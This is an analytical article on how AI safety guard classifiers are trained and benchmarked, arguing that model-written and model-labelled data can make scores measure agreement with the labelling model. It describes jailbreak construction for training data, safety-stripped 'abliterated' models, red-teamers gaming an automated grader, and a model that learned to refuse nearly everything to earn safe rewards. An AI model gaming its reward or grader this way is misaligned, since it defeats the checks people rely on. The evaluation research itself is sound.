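# Circularity in model-generated safety supervision: what guard benchmarks measure when AI models write and label the data

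## Guard models, their benchmarks and their labels

A guard model is a classifier that marks text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. Most current guards are fairly small language models fine-tuned for this task. Well-known families include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's Nemotron safety models, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Developers compare guards by their scores on public benchmarks, which are collections of labeled prompts or responses. Other AI models now write and label much of the data used for these guards, which raises doubt about what the scores measure.

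Guards give verdicts on prompts, which are what the user asks, and on responses, which are what the AI system writes back. The Qwen3Guard technical report (Qwen, 2025) gives "How to make a cake" as a prompt that a guard should pass. The developers paired it in training with the same question about a bomb, so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a danger sign. For responses, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. An explanation of the command is a safe response. A refusal on the grounds that violence is wrong is useless but also safe, so WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether the response is a refusal.

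The guard receives one block of text containing instructions, a list of harm categories, the conversation, and the format for the answer. It generates a line or two, and ordinary software turns that into a decision. Qwen3Guard can also label content "controversial" when its harm depends on context, and whoever runs the guard decides whether to count that label as safe or unsafe.

### Filters, judges and reward signals

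The most familiar use of a guard model is as a filter. An input guard screens the prompt before it reaches the main model, and an output guard screens the reply before it reaches the user. Rao and colleagues simulated this by placing WildGuard around an open chat model, Tulu-2, and replacing any exchange the guard flagged with a refusal. The success rate of adversarial harmful prompts fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 0.4%. They used GPT-4 to judge which replies counted as refusals.

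That last detail is an example of a model acting as a judge. In a safety evaluation, researchers send harmful requests to a model and must then sort thousands of replies. For *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) had three trained annotators label 3,000 replies, then tried five automatic filters in their place. Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier, matched the human labels 72% of the time, while a prompted GPT-4 did best at 89%. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a dedicated judge on data distilled from GPT-4. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set, compared with 88% for GPT-4 with an earlier judging prompt. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts this classifier among HarmBench's main components. HarmBench's main measure, the attack success rate,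 is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful, so any error by the judge affects the result.

Guards also supply reward signals in training. Qwen trained a small chat model by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when Qwen3Guard marked both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In the model's non-reasoning mode, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing is an easy way to get a safe label. A second reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, brought the rate down to 5.3%. Qwen evaluated the results with WildGuard and a larger Qwen model, since the trained model might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard. The model trained with the second reward had a safety rate of 98.1% according to WildGuard and 86.5% according to the larger Qwen model.

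### How the scores work

Every verdict depends on a safety policy, the written rules that define what counts as unsafe for a given developer or dataset. A benchmark's reference labels come from applying such a policy to its items, and they count as correct whether a person or a model produced them. A guard is scored by comparing its verdicts with these labels.

Take an invented test of 200 prompts, of which the reference labels mark 80 as unsafe and 120 as safe.

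| | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard: unsafe | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Guard: safe | 8 | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the guard's alarms that the reference labels confirm: 72 of 90, or 0.80. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard catches: 72 of 80, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 18 of 120, or 0.15. (Some benchmarks report specificity, which is one minus this rate.) F1, the usual headline score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

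F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85

F1 can also be computed directly from the counts. Twice the 72 shared alarms is 144, and dividing that by the sum of 144, the 18 false alarms and the 8 misses gives 144/170, the same 0.85. The 102 prompts that both sides call safe do not enter the formula. The formula is also symmetric. If the guard's verdicts and the reference labels swapped roles, the 18 and the 8 would change places and F1 would stay at 0.85. F1 therefore measures the overlap between two sets of verdicts, and it measures accuracy only to the extent that the reference labels are correct.

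Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. In the example, the guard and the reference labels agree on 174 of 200 prompts, or 87%. Two raters who flagged 45% and 40% of prompts at random would agree on 51%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), which is about 0.73. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

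Correcting for chance agreement matters most where unsafe items are rare. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 96% agreement among annotators on a trial batch in which 7% of prompts were toxic, but two people who each marked 7% of prompts as toxic at random would agree about 87% of the time. Vidgen and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 92% of their labelled replies, with a kappa of 0.83.

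### The seven shared prompt sets

Guard papers use much the same tests. Rao and colleagues scored WildGuard's prompt classifications on five public benchmarks and one of their own, WildGuardTest. Qwen used the same six and added Aegis 2.0.

The oldest of these benchmarks is the OpenAI Moderation set. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released it with *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes OpenAI's moderation classifier. ToxicChat contains prompts that real users typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023. NVIDIA produced both Aegis sets. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes its enlarged successor. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench were originally tests of chat models, and guard developers have reused their prompts.

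The counts in the last column are those that Rao and colleagues used, except for Aegis 2.0.

| Set | Paper | Who wrote the prompts | Who labelled the prompts | Safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Lin and colleagues | Real users of a chatbot demo | Four researchers; Perspective API alone passed low-scoring prompts; GPT-4 as a second check | 2,491 / 362 (human-labelled part) |
| OpenAI Moderation | Markov and colleagues | Web text from Common Crawl, plus model-generated text | OpenAI's labelling to its own policy, which relies on human annotators and audits | 1,158 / 522 |
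| Aegis | Ghosh and colleagues | People, for an earlier Anthropic dataset | Twelve annotators, at least three per item | 126 / 233 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Ghosh and colleagues | Four earlier collections, one of them AI-assisted | Human majority vote | 1,984 in all |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Vidgen and colleagues | The paper's authors, by hand | Unsafe by design | 0 / 100 |
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | The paper's authors, by hand, guided by a GPT-4 summary of four companies' policies | Unsafe by design | 0 / 239 |
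| WildGuardTest | Rao and colleagues | Mostly AI models | Human majority vote, with a GPT-4 check | 946 / 810 |

People either assigned most of these prompt labels or wrote the prompts to be unsafe. A guard that learned from a model's verdicts and then scores well on Aegis has matched the labels of human annotators, so that result is not circular. The objection that models are grading models therefore doesn't apply to every guard benchmark.

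AI models also do some of the labeling work in datasets annotated by people. In the first stage of ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues removed 4,668 of 7,599 prompts from the annotators' queue because Perspective gave them low toxicity scores. They estimated from their trial batch that this would miss about one toxic prompt in 48, and they left these prompts out of their own evaluation. They then used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts that the annotators had overlooked. Prompt and response labels in the same dataset can also come from different sources. The Aegis annotators judged whole conversations. For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues used that human verdict as the prompt label, but where it was "unsafe" they took the response label from a jury of three language models, whose votes they combined. They chose the jury's members and instructions by how well the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's.

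Human labels also have weaknesses. The Aegis annotators agreed with one another only about 74% of the time. OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI each built a guard alongside their test set, so the annotators for those sets followed the guard developer's rules.

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain no safe prompts, so a guard cannot raise false alarms on them. Precision is always 1, and a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 100. F1 also overstates the share of harmful prompts that weak guards catch. Qwen reports an F1 of 83.7 for ShieldGemma-9B on SimpleSafetyTests, which means it caught 72 of the 100 prompts. All 100 are extreme requests, such as how to make a bomb.

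### Larger comparisons

Other projects pool many datasets. GuardBench (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) covers 40 datasets and 13 models. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) notes that most of those models were versions of Llama Guard or older content-moderation classifiers, and that the datasets don't share a set of harm categories.

Harsh and colleagues' own comparison, dated April 2026, runs 14 guards on 79,331 items. Its labels are much further from human judgement than those of the seven prompt sets. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets with Perspective scores, supplies 67,521 of the items (85%). Harsh and colleagues marked a snippet unsafe if any of seven scores exceeded 0.5, and safe otherwise. All 35,938 safe items in the benchmark come from this source, so Perspective alone determines what counts as a false alarm. The 4-billion-parameter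 Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 84%, but its precision of 69% implies that it flagged about 46% of the supposedly safe items. The benchmark counts all of those flags as errors. Some surely are, but others may be correct flags on harmful text that Perspective scored too low.

Harsh and colleagues also varied the 0.5 threshold and rescored their top five guards. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the share of items labelled unsafe from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen3Guard's F1 falls from 0.82, the best of the five, to 0.49, the worst. They conclude that the rankings are stable. On recall, the measure they prefer, Qwen3Guard at least stays first, but the order on F1 changes a good deal, even though the guards' verdicts stay the same and only the labels change.

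*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a smaller comparison by the research firm Artificial Analysis, covers 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are among those tested, and states that it carried out the analysis independently. It calls the work exploratory and not a full benchmark launch.

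The headline score averages F1 over the three sets with equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts for about as much as eleven from ToxicChat. The ToxicChat run has 5,083 prompts, the same number as the full test split, so it appears to include about 2,200 prompts whose safe labels came only from Perspective. These prompts probably have little effect on F1, because a safe prompt can lower a guard's score only if the guard flags it.

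In both comparisons the labelling model, meaning an AI model whose verdicts serve as labels, is an old toxicity classifier that is not closely related to most of the guards. The harder case is one where the guard learned from the labelling model, or from a model of the same family, because the benchmark can then miss errors that the two share. Suppose such a model had labelled the 200 prompts in the worked example and had wrongly passed 20 harmful ones as safe. A guard trained on its verdicts might well pass the same 20. They would then be among the 102 prompts that both call safe, which F1 ignores. The guard would have caught 72 of 100 harmful prompts instead of 72 of 80. Its F1 against the truth would be 0.76, but its F1 on the benchmark would still be 0.85.

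## Where models write and label the safety data

Circularity, as in that example, means that the reference labels and the guard under test derive from the same model or from models of one family. It can't be detected from a benchmark score, so one has to check how developers built the training and test data and where they used a model for work a person might have done.

### What models do at each stage

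Developers generate the prompts first, by describing a kind of harm and having a language model write requests that fit the description. People still choose the harms and may supply a few examples. Astroware AI generated 1,259,451 prompts for its guard *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) from a written policy with 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The subcategory largely determines the label, so nobody has to read a prompt to label it. Because the training, evaluation and test portions all come from this corpus, a high score on the test portion would mainly show that the guard had learned how the generator writes. For their main comparison, the developers used the seven public prompt sets instead.

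Responses are harder to generate, because a guard must train on unsafe replies and most chat models refuse to write them. Developers therefore use base models, which have had no safety training, or "abliterated" models, whose safety training has been removed. For *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba collected replies from Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models and from abliterated versions of them. The same models then rewrote evasive replies into helpful and harmless ones, so that the guard would learn to allow such answers. People choose the models and write the instructions, but the guard trains only on the kinds of unsafe reply that those models produce.

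The next stage is labelling. An auto-label is a label assigned by one or more models instead of a person. At Alibaba, one large model wrote a label with a rationale, and a second large model checked it. Other developers have several models vote. For *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese-language guard, four models from Chinese organisations voted on whether each item was safe, and a fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, broke ties. People still write the policy that the models apply, and they often label a small sample by hand as a check. People do more in some projects. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from nine existing safety datasets, in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic vote on new labels and human experts then adjudicate.

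Many developers also discard items on which the labels conflict. For *ExpGuard* (2026), a guard for specialised fields, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each assigned a harm category or marked the item harmless. The developers kept an item only if at least two of the three models chose exactly the same category, which excluded 4.8% of the samples. A further check removed items whose label contradicted the one intended at generation. This filtering removes a lot of muddled text, but it also removes hard cases, since disagreement is often the only visible sign that an item is hard. It also fails to catch mistakes that the models share.

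A model's label may also conflict with a person's. Alibaba relabelled data from many public collections under one policy, including BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with human labels. The verdict flipped between safe and unsafe for about 10% of the data, and Alibaba dropped some of these samples to give the guard a more coherent standard to learn. Dropping a sample is reasonable when the flip reflects a difference of policy, but when the person was right and the model wrong, it removes a label that could have corrected the model.

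Models can also determine which items people review. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuard's English training data, ran them on the rest, and sent human annotators only the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. This focuses annotators on borderline cases. But if the original labels contain a consistent mistake, the classifiers would learn it and score similar prompts outside that range, so annotators would not see them.

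Translation extends these practices to other languages. Alibaba had DeepSeek-V3 translate BeaverTails into 25 languages, kept the original labels, and removed items that the verifier model labeled differently. Qwen used its own translation system, Qwen-MT, to translate training data into 15 additional languages, with automatic checks and a manual review of random samples. A translation normally keeps the original label, so a wrong label in English can be repeated in all 15 translations. Qwen also used Qwen-MT to translate four public test sets into Chinese, so the same system translated both training data for its guard and the questions in these Chinese tests.

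The last stage is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the labels of a teacher. Alibaba distilled its 8-billion-parameter guard into a faster one with 0.6 billion parameters. Distillation adds no new human judgement, so the student can be no more independent of the earlier labelling models than its teacher was.

### WildGuardMix

WildGuardMix, released in 2024, consists of WildGuard's training set, WildGuardTrain, and its test set, WildGuardTest. Developers of later guards have reused both, so how the data was built matters for those guards too.

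Rao and colleagues started from 13 kinds of harm, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Within each kind, they listed narrow topics by hand, such as body shaming. They gave GPT-4 a topic and the definition of its category, and asked for three realistic requests that a language model ought to refuse. GPT-4's standard for what to refuse therefore shaped the harmful examples. Software then removed near-duplicates. For harmless prompts, they asked GPT-4 for requests that only look dangerous, and gave a question about how to smash a ball in tennis as an example.

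Some of these prompts then became jailbreaks, which use tricks to disguise a request and get past a model's safeguards. The tricks came from real users' messages in two public logs of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, picked out potentially harmful messages, and GPT-4 separated the trick in each one from the underlying request. Rao and colleagues then rewrote plain prompts, using two to seven randomly chosen tricks for each. They did this to harmless prompts too, so that a guard could not treat every disguise as a sign of harm.

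Eight language models wrote the responses, including GPT-3.5, a Llama 3 model and three variants called Dolphin. Each prompt came with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse. Because the models often refused even harmless requests, the instruction to comply also assured them that the request was not harmful. GPT-4 wrote more responses of the types that an early version of the classifier had misclassified, mostly answers that comply but include a warning.

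GPT-4 then labelled the items on three questions: whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. When GPT-4's labels didn't match an item's intended category, Rao and colleagues moved the item to another category. They also had people label a sample of 500 items, and GPT-4 matched the majority human label on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the question. The finished training set has 86,759 items.

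| Part of WildGuardTrain | Items | Who wrote the prompts | Source of the harm labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with responses | 35,642 | Models, chiefly GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 | Models, chiefly GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Responses with warnings and other complications | 3,501 | Chiefly GPT-4 | GPT-4, by writing to order |
| Messages from real users | 1,888 | Chatbot users | OpenAI Moderation API |
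| Prompts from older safety datasets | 9,491 | Human annotators | The older datasets |

Models wrote the first three parts, which make up 87% of the items. People wrote the other 13%, but an automatic classifier labelled the real users' messages. So people could have labelled at most 9,491 items, or 11%.

When Rao and colleagues trained a version of WildGuard without the 1,888 prompts from real users, about 2% of the data, its F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. ToxicChat also consists of messages from real users, and a guard evidently learns little about how such people write from the other 98% of the training set.

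People had a much bigger role in the test set. WildGuardTest began as 1,725 prompt-response pairs from the synthetic part of the process, so models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Three people then labelled each pair on the same three questions. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses. Rao and colleagues took the majority verdict and removed items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was one of the choices. (The published counts don't quite fit together. Three questions about 1,725 pairs allow at most 5,175 labels, and the paper reports 5,299.)

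At the end, Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 again to classify the whole test set, and they manually inspected the items on which its label differed from the majority human label. They did not recheck items on which the two labels agreed, whether or not those labels were correct.

### Qwen3Guard

In 2025 Qwen assembled a training set of 1.19 million samples, more than ten times as large as WildGuard's. About 27% are in Chinese, 22% in English and the rest in other languages. Humans wrote or annotated some of the samples, but Qwen used its own models for much of the work that GPT-4 did for WildGuard, and for some additional tasks.

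Qwen divided its safety policy into narrow categories, collected seed prompts for each, and had language models write similar ones. To vary the wording, it gave the models one keyword at a time, such as "TNT" or "black powder" for explosives. It generated unsafe responses with a base model, Qwen2.5-72B. It also collected the written reasoning of several open models, including DeepSeek-R1, because a guard may have to screen reasoning as well.

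Qwen had several of its models judge each unlabelled item, then combined their votes. It used a small hand-labelled sample to decide how to combine them, and the resulting labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. For the harm category and for refusals, it used the most common answer.

The data at this point contained few examples of "controversial" content. Qwen manufactured them from a side effect of training. It had noticed that the mix of examples moves a guard's threshold: with twice the proportion of safe examples, a model began to pass borderline items that it had previously flagged. So Qwen split the training data into halves, A and B. On half A it trained two models with different mixes, one of which tended to call items unsafe and the other to call them safe. Both models then labelled half B, and any item on which they conflicted became "controversial".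 Qwen repeated the procedure with the halves exchanged. (Its description gives the extra safe examples to the stricter model. That is the reverse of what its own observation implies, so one of the two statements is probably a slip.)

This procedure labels an item controversial when it falls between the thresholds of two models, and no person makes that judgment. The width of that region depends on how far apart Qwen set the thresholds. Qwen calibrated the two mixes on its validation set, but the guard's middle category still mostly reflects where Qwen models differ, which may not be where people disagree.

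In the distillation step that followed, Qwen split the data in two again, trained a Qwen3-32B teacher on one half and used it to correct the labels of the other. This raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 on the public English benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.1 points. People labelled or wrote most of the prompts in those benchmarks, so this small gain is some evidence that the teacher removed real errors and didn't just make the labels uniform.

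The finished guards are also fine-tuned Qwen3 models, so the labellers, translator, teacher and student all come from one model family. People wrote the policy, chose the seeds and keywords, labelled the reference sample and reviewed some translations. If Qwen models tend to overlook some kind of harm, the developers' main chance to notice it before testing is the small hand-labelled sample.

Qwen also trained a second guard, Stream Qwen3Guard, which judges a response as the chat model writes it, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Training it required labels showing where in a response the harm begins, and labeling 1.19 million samples by hand would be impractical. Qwen instead cut each unsafe response off after every token, had several models continue it, and used the first Qwen3Guard to judge the continuations. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, a larger Qwen model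 judged the unfinished text without the continuations. The harm was taken to begin at the first token where both tests were positive. Qwen chose the 85% threshold because it matched human annotations well in a pilot. The second guard therefore learned from labels that the first had helped to make, but Qwen tested its timing against human labels. People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and the guard's first alarm fell in that sentence about 86% of the time.

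### Human labels, written rules and re-annotation

People had a larger role in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, a collection of 34,248 samples. Ghosh and colleagues took the prompts from earlier datasets and had a Mistral model write responses. That model complied with many harmful requests, so they had Google's Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 refusals. Twelve annotators made 86,736 judgements, and staff audited 10% to 15% of each batch.

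The jury had to identify responses that were only polite refusals in conversations that people had labeled unsafe. It consisted of two Mistral models and Gemma-2-27B, the model that had written the refusals.

Licence terms kept Ghosh and colleagues from using WildGuard as the labeller, so they matched the jury to it. WildGuard had been trained mostly on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 therefore influenced the response labels in Aegis 2.0 without producing any of them, and a reader would not suspect this from the names of the three jury models alone.

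*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's guards, which learn from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the chemical-weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. A model that has not been trained to be harmless writes queries for each entry, and then harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the text or wrap it in known jailbreaks, and a model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. People wrote the constitution, and outside contractors collected a pool of harmless material.

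The testing relied much less on matching labels. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a single method that worked on all ten. Such attacks can expose gaps in the constitution or the generated data that a test set from the same generator could not. However, models graded the answers by comparing them with lists of key points taken from an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful attackers had mainly exploited this grading, for instance with very long answers that gained points because of their length.

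The guards in that trial, which Anthropic had set to be very cautious, would also have refused about 44% of real, ordinary conversations with its chatbot. A later version, with a much longer list of harmless content and recalibrated thresholds, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, still lists training data closer to production traffic as a possible improvement.

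In the most recent large example, *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,918,565 labelled samples from public safety datasets and had GLM-5.1, a large Chinese language model, annotate them again. For each sample, GLM-5.1 wrote out its reasoning and then gave the user's intent, a risk category and a safety label. If the safety label matched the original one, the sample stayed in the data. If it did not, GLM-5.1 tried three more times. If all three attempts agreed on a new label, human experts confirmed or rejected the change. If the attempts disagreed, the sample became a "borderline" case.

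The experts therefore saw only the corrections that GLM-5.1 proposed on every attempt. They did not check samples where it agreed with the old label, though agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct when that label came from a model too. They also did not check the borderline cases. Like Qwen's controversial items, these mark where model labels were inconsistent, in this case across repeated attempts by one model.

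This procedure retained 1,121,574 samples, and balancing the categories reduced them to 811,897. The first figure is puzzling because Liu and colleagues describe dropping a sample only when an expert rejects a proposed correction, which would mean that experts rejected nearly 800,000 samples. Some other filter, such as the removal of duplicates, probably removed most of them. If so, humans contributed less to this dataset than the description suggests.

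### A test set without human labels

People had some part in the labels or the tests for all the datasets above, but almost none in the test set for *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025). The two researchers, from the software company ServiceNow, wanted to extract confidence scores from Llama Guard, which outputs the harm categories that a text violates but not the probability of each. They generated their own test set because Meta had published no test data for Llama Guard and no public benchmark used its categories.

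Abliterated versions of Qwen's QwQ-32B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Microsoft's small Phi-3 generated the texts. Each text had to violate at least two or three categories of Llama Guard 3's taxonomy. Three language models then assigned categories to every text, and a text stayed only if at least two of them agreed with the intended answer. This left 2,300 texts, which Praharaj and Kasundra call a "gold standard".

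A text enters the dataset only if the models agree on its label, and no person compares it with the written definition of its category. When the generator misunderstands a category, the models that check its text reject it if they read the category correctly, but if they misread it in the same way, the text stays and its wrong label becomes the reference. Meta's taxonomy also defines the right answers, and a Llama model helped make the data used to test Llama Guard.

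The scores are consistent with a test that favours such models, though they don't prove it. F1 here measures how well a guard names the categories. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.70 on the generated set and 0.42 on BeaverTails, where the labels come from people. Part of that gap must come from the categories, because BeaverTails has its own taxonomy. The result for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with no special training as a guard, may be more telling. It matched Llama Guard 3 on the generated set, at 0.70, but scored lower on BeaverTails, at 0.37. Since the dedicated guard did no better than a general model of the same family on the generated set, that set may be measuring how Llama models read category names.

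None of this undermines the main finding. Praharaj and Kasundra were comparing ways to compute confidence, and their best method improved Llama Guard 3's F1 on both datasets, from 0.70 to 0.77 on the generated one and from 0.42 to 0.45 on BeaverTails. They also acknowledge that generated text may lack the ambiguity of real harmful content. It would be a problem if someone else adopted the generated set as a benchmark for guards and took the term "gold standard" literally.

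### How the origin of labels gets lost

Something similar has already happened to WildGuardTrain. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) present a very small guard (0.3 billion parameters) that Fastino Labs trained on this data. They state in the appendix that WildGuardTrain provides "human-annotated labels" for prompt safety, response safety and refusals, and that they used them without modification.

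The WildGuard paper contradicts this. Rao and colleagues had people label the test set and the 500 audited items. GPT-4 supplied most of the training labels, and OpenAI's Moderation API supplied those for real users' messages. Only the 11% of prompts taken from older datasets could have human labels. Ghosh and colleagues' table of safety datasets also marks WildGuardMix's training set as not human-labelled. The confusion probably arises because Rao and colleagues call WildGuardTest human-annotated, and it shares a name and a download page with the training set.

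The mistake affects how Zaratiana and colleagues present their own method. They used GPT-4.1 to add harm categories and jailbreak types to the data, and they rightly warn that these automatic labels provide only weak supervision. By that standard, most of their safety labels are weak supervision too. They add that the main harmfulness benchmarks are independent of the GPT-4.1 labels. The benchmarks' reference labels are independent, but GLiGuard's verdicts depend on GPT-4.1 because the guard calls a prompt unsafe whenever it predicts a harm category, even if its separate safety verdict is "safe". This rule raised its average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7.

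Other summaries are less misleading about where the data came from. A table in *HaloGuard 1.0* describes WildGuard's data as collected and annotated. It doesn't mention that models wrote 87% of the training items, although it marks other guards' data as synthetic. Ghosh and colleagues list Aegis 2.0's training set as human-labelled, which is correct for prompts but only partly correct for responses.

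Such errors matter because few people trace a dataset back through its predecessors. GLiGuard scores 87.5 on the prompts of WildGuardTest, which were labelled by people. But the guard learned mainly from GPT-4's labels, GPT-4 helped write the test prompts, and the human test labels were rechecked where GPT-4 disagreed with them. Someone who relied on GLiGuard's appendix would think the score showed that a guard trained on human judgements had matched other human judgements.

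## The view that scores measure agreement with the labelling model

On the most sceptical reading of guard benchmarks, a score measures only how often the guard agrees with whoever or whatever produced the reference labels. If a model related to the guard produced them, some of that agreement may come from both models making the same mistakes. The argument starts from some short algebra, and most of the evidence for it comes from other fields, especially search engine evaluation.

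### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that every item really is either safe or unsafe under some fixed policy. Let g be the share of items that the guard gets wrong, e the share that the reference labels get wrong, and c the share on which both are wrong. The guard matches the reference label when both are right, which happens on 1 − g − e + c of the items. (Subtracting g and e removes the shared errors twice, so c goes back in once.) It also matches when both are wrong, because with only two possible labels, two wrong labels are always the same. That adds another c:

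measured accuracy = 1 − g − e + 2c

The guard's true accuracy is 1 − g, so the benchmark score is off by 2c − e. The score is too high if the guard repeats more than half of the reference labels' errors, and too low if it repeats fewer than half.

Random mistakes in the labels therefore usually lower a guard's score. If the guard and the labels are each wrong on 10% of items, independently of each other, both are wrong on about 1%, and the guard's measured accuracy is 82% instead of 90%. A perfect copy of the labelling model has the same errors as the labels, so g, e and c are all equal and it scores 100%, however bad the labels are. A guard that never made a mistake would score only 1 − e, or 67% if the labelling model got a third of the items wrong.

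Developers mostly use benchmarks to compare guards, and the labels' error rate cancels out of that comparison. The difference between two guards' scores equals the difference in their true accuracy plus twice the difference in how often they share the labels' errors. If one guard's rate of shared errors is 3 percentage points higher than its rival's, it can be 6 points less accurate and still get the same score.

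Guard papers usually report F1 instead of accuracy, but F1 has much the same problem. It excludes harmful items that both the guard and the labels miss, as in the example of 200 prompts, and harmless items that both wrongly flag count as true positives.

A score alone can't separate how often a guard errs from how often it shares the labels' errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a guard that errs on 2% of items and one that errs on 15% will both have a measured accuracy of 90% if half of each guard's errors match errors in the labels. Telling the two guards apart requires knowing which labels are wrong.

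### When people inspect only the disagreements

A benchmark can have human labels and still favour a labelling model. In an invented test of 1,000 items, people mislabel 100 and a labelling model mislabels 100, with 30 errors in common. The two sets of labels conflict on the 70 items where only the people are wrong and the 70 where only the model is. Even if the benchmark's developers inspect those 140 items and settle every one correctly, they never check the 30 that both mislabelled, so those wrong labels stay in the benchmark and match the model's.

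Suppose a benchmark scores two guards that are both truly 90% accurate. One is a copy of the labelling model, and the other makes its errors independently of that model.

| Reference labels | Wrong labels | Copy of the labelling model | Guard with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, uninspected | 100 | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| After inspection of the disagreements | 30 | 93.0% | 87.6% |

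For the copy after inspection, g is 0.10 and both e and c are 0.03, which gives 93.0%. For the independent guard, c is 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003, which gives 87.6%.

The inspection made the labels far more accurate. Half of the inspected items had a wrong label, compared with a tenth of the whole set. But the labelling model also makes every error that remains. The gap between two equally good guards has grown from 4.0 to 5.4 points, and the copy now scores above its true accuracy.

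Rao and colleagues used this procedure for WildGuardTest, with GPT-4 as the labelling model. Any resulting bias would favour GPT-4, which they also tested as a classifier, and guards trained on its labels, including WildGuard.

The agreement rate is not enough to work out the size of that bias. In the audit of the training data, GPT-4 matched the majority human label on 92% of prompts. Suppose it also disagreed with people on 8% of the test prompts. The disagreement rate equals the sum of the two error rates minus twice the rate of shared errors. If people and GPT-4 each erred on 4% of prompts and never on the same one, they would disagree on 8%, and a perfect inspection of the disagreements would leave no wrong labels. They would also disagree on 8% if each erred on 10% of prompts and 6% were shared errors, but then 6% of the labels would stay wrong after inspection, all in GPT-4's favour.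 The annotators' modest agreement with one another suggests that many of these prompts were hard to judge, which makes the second case difficult to rule out.

### The dispute over search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued over the same problem for several years. Their tests consist of queries, documents and relevance judgments, which record whether a document answers a query. The best-known tests come from TREC, an annual evaluation campaign run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. About six contractors spend two to four weeks making the judgments for a typical TREC task, and a language model can make them much more cheaply. Judging relevance closely resembles judging safety, since in both cases the judge reads a text and classifies it under written instructions.

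*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the case for and against using models as judges. One of its objections is circularity, since a model that can judge relevance can also rank documents. If the same model does both, its evaluation will be "overinflated, possibly with perfect performance." Search systems that estimate relevance in a very different way, such as by matching words, might score lower because of that difference.

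They also considered two replies. The first is that the labelling model may need too much compute to run inside a search engine. They answer that it could still re-order a short list of results. This reply is even weaker for guards, because the purpose of distillation is to train a model that needs less compute to reproduce the labelling model's verdicts. The second reply is that the labelling model may have information that the search system lacks. But if people supply that information, human annotators remain essential, and if a machine collects it, the search system could probably get it too.

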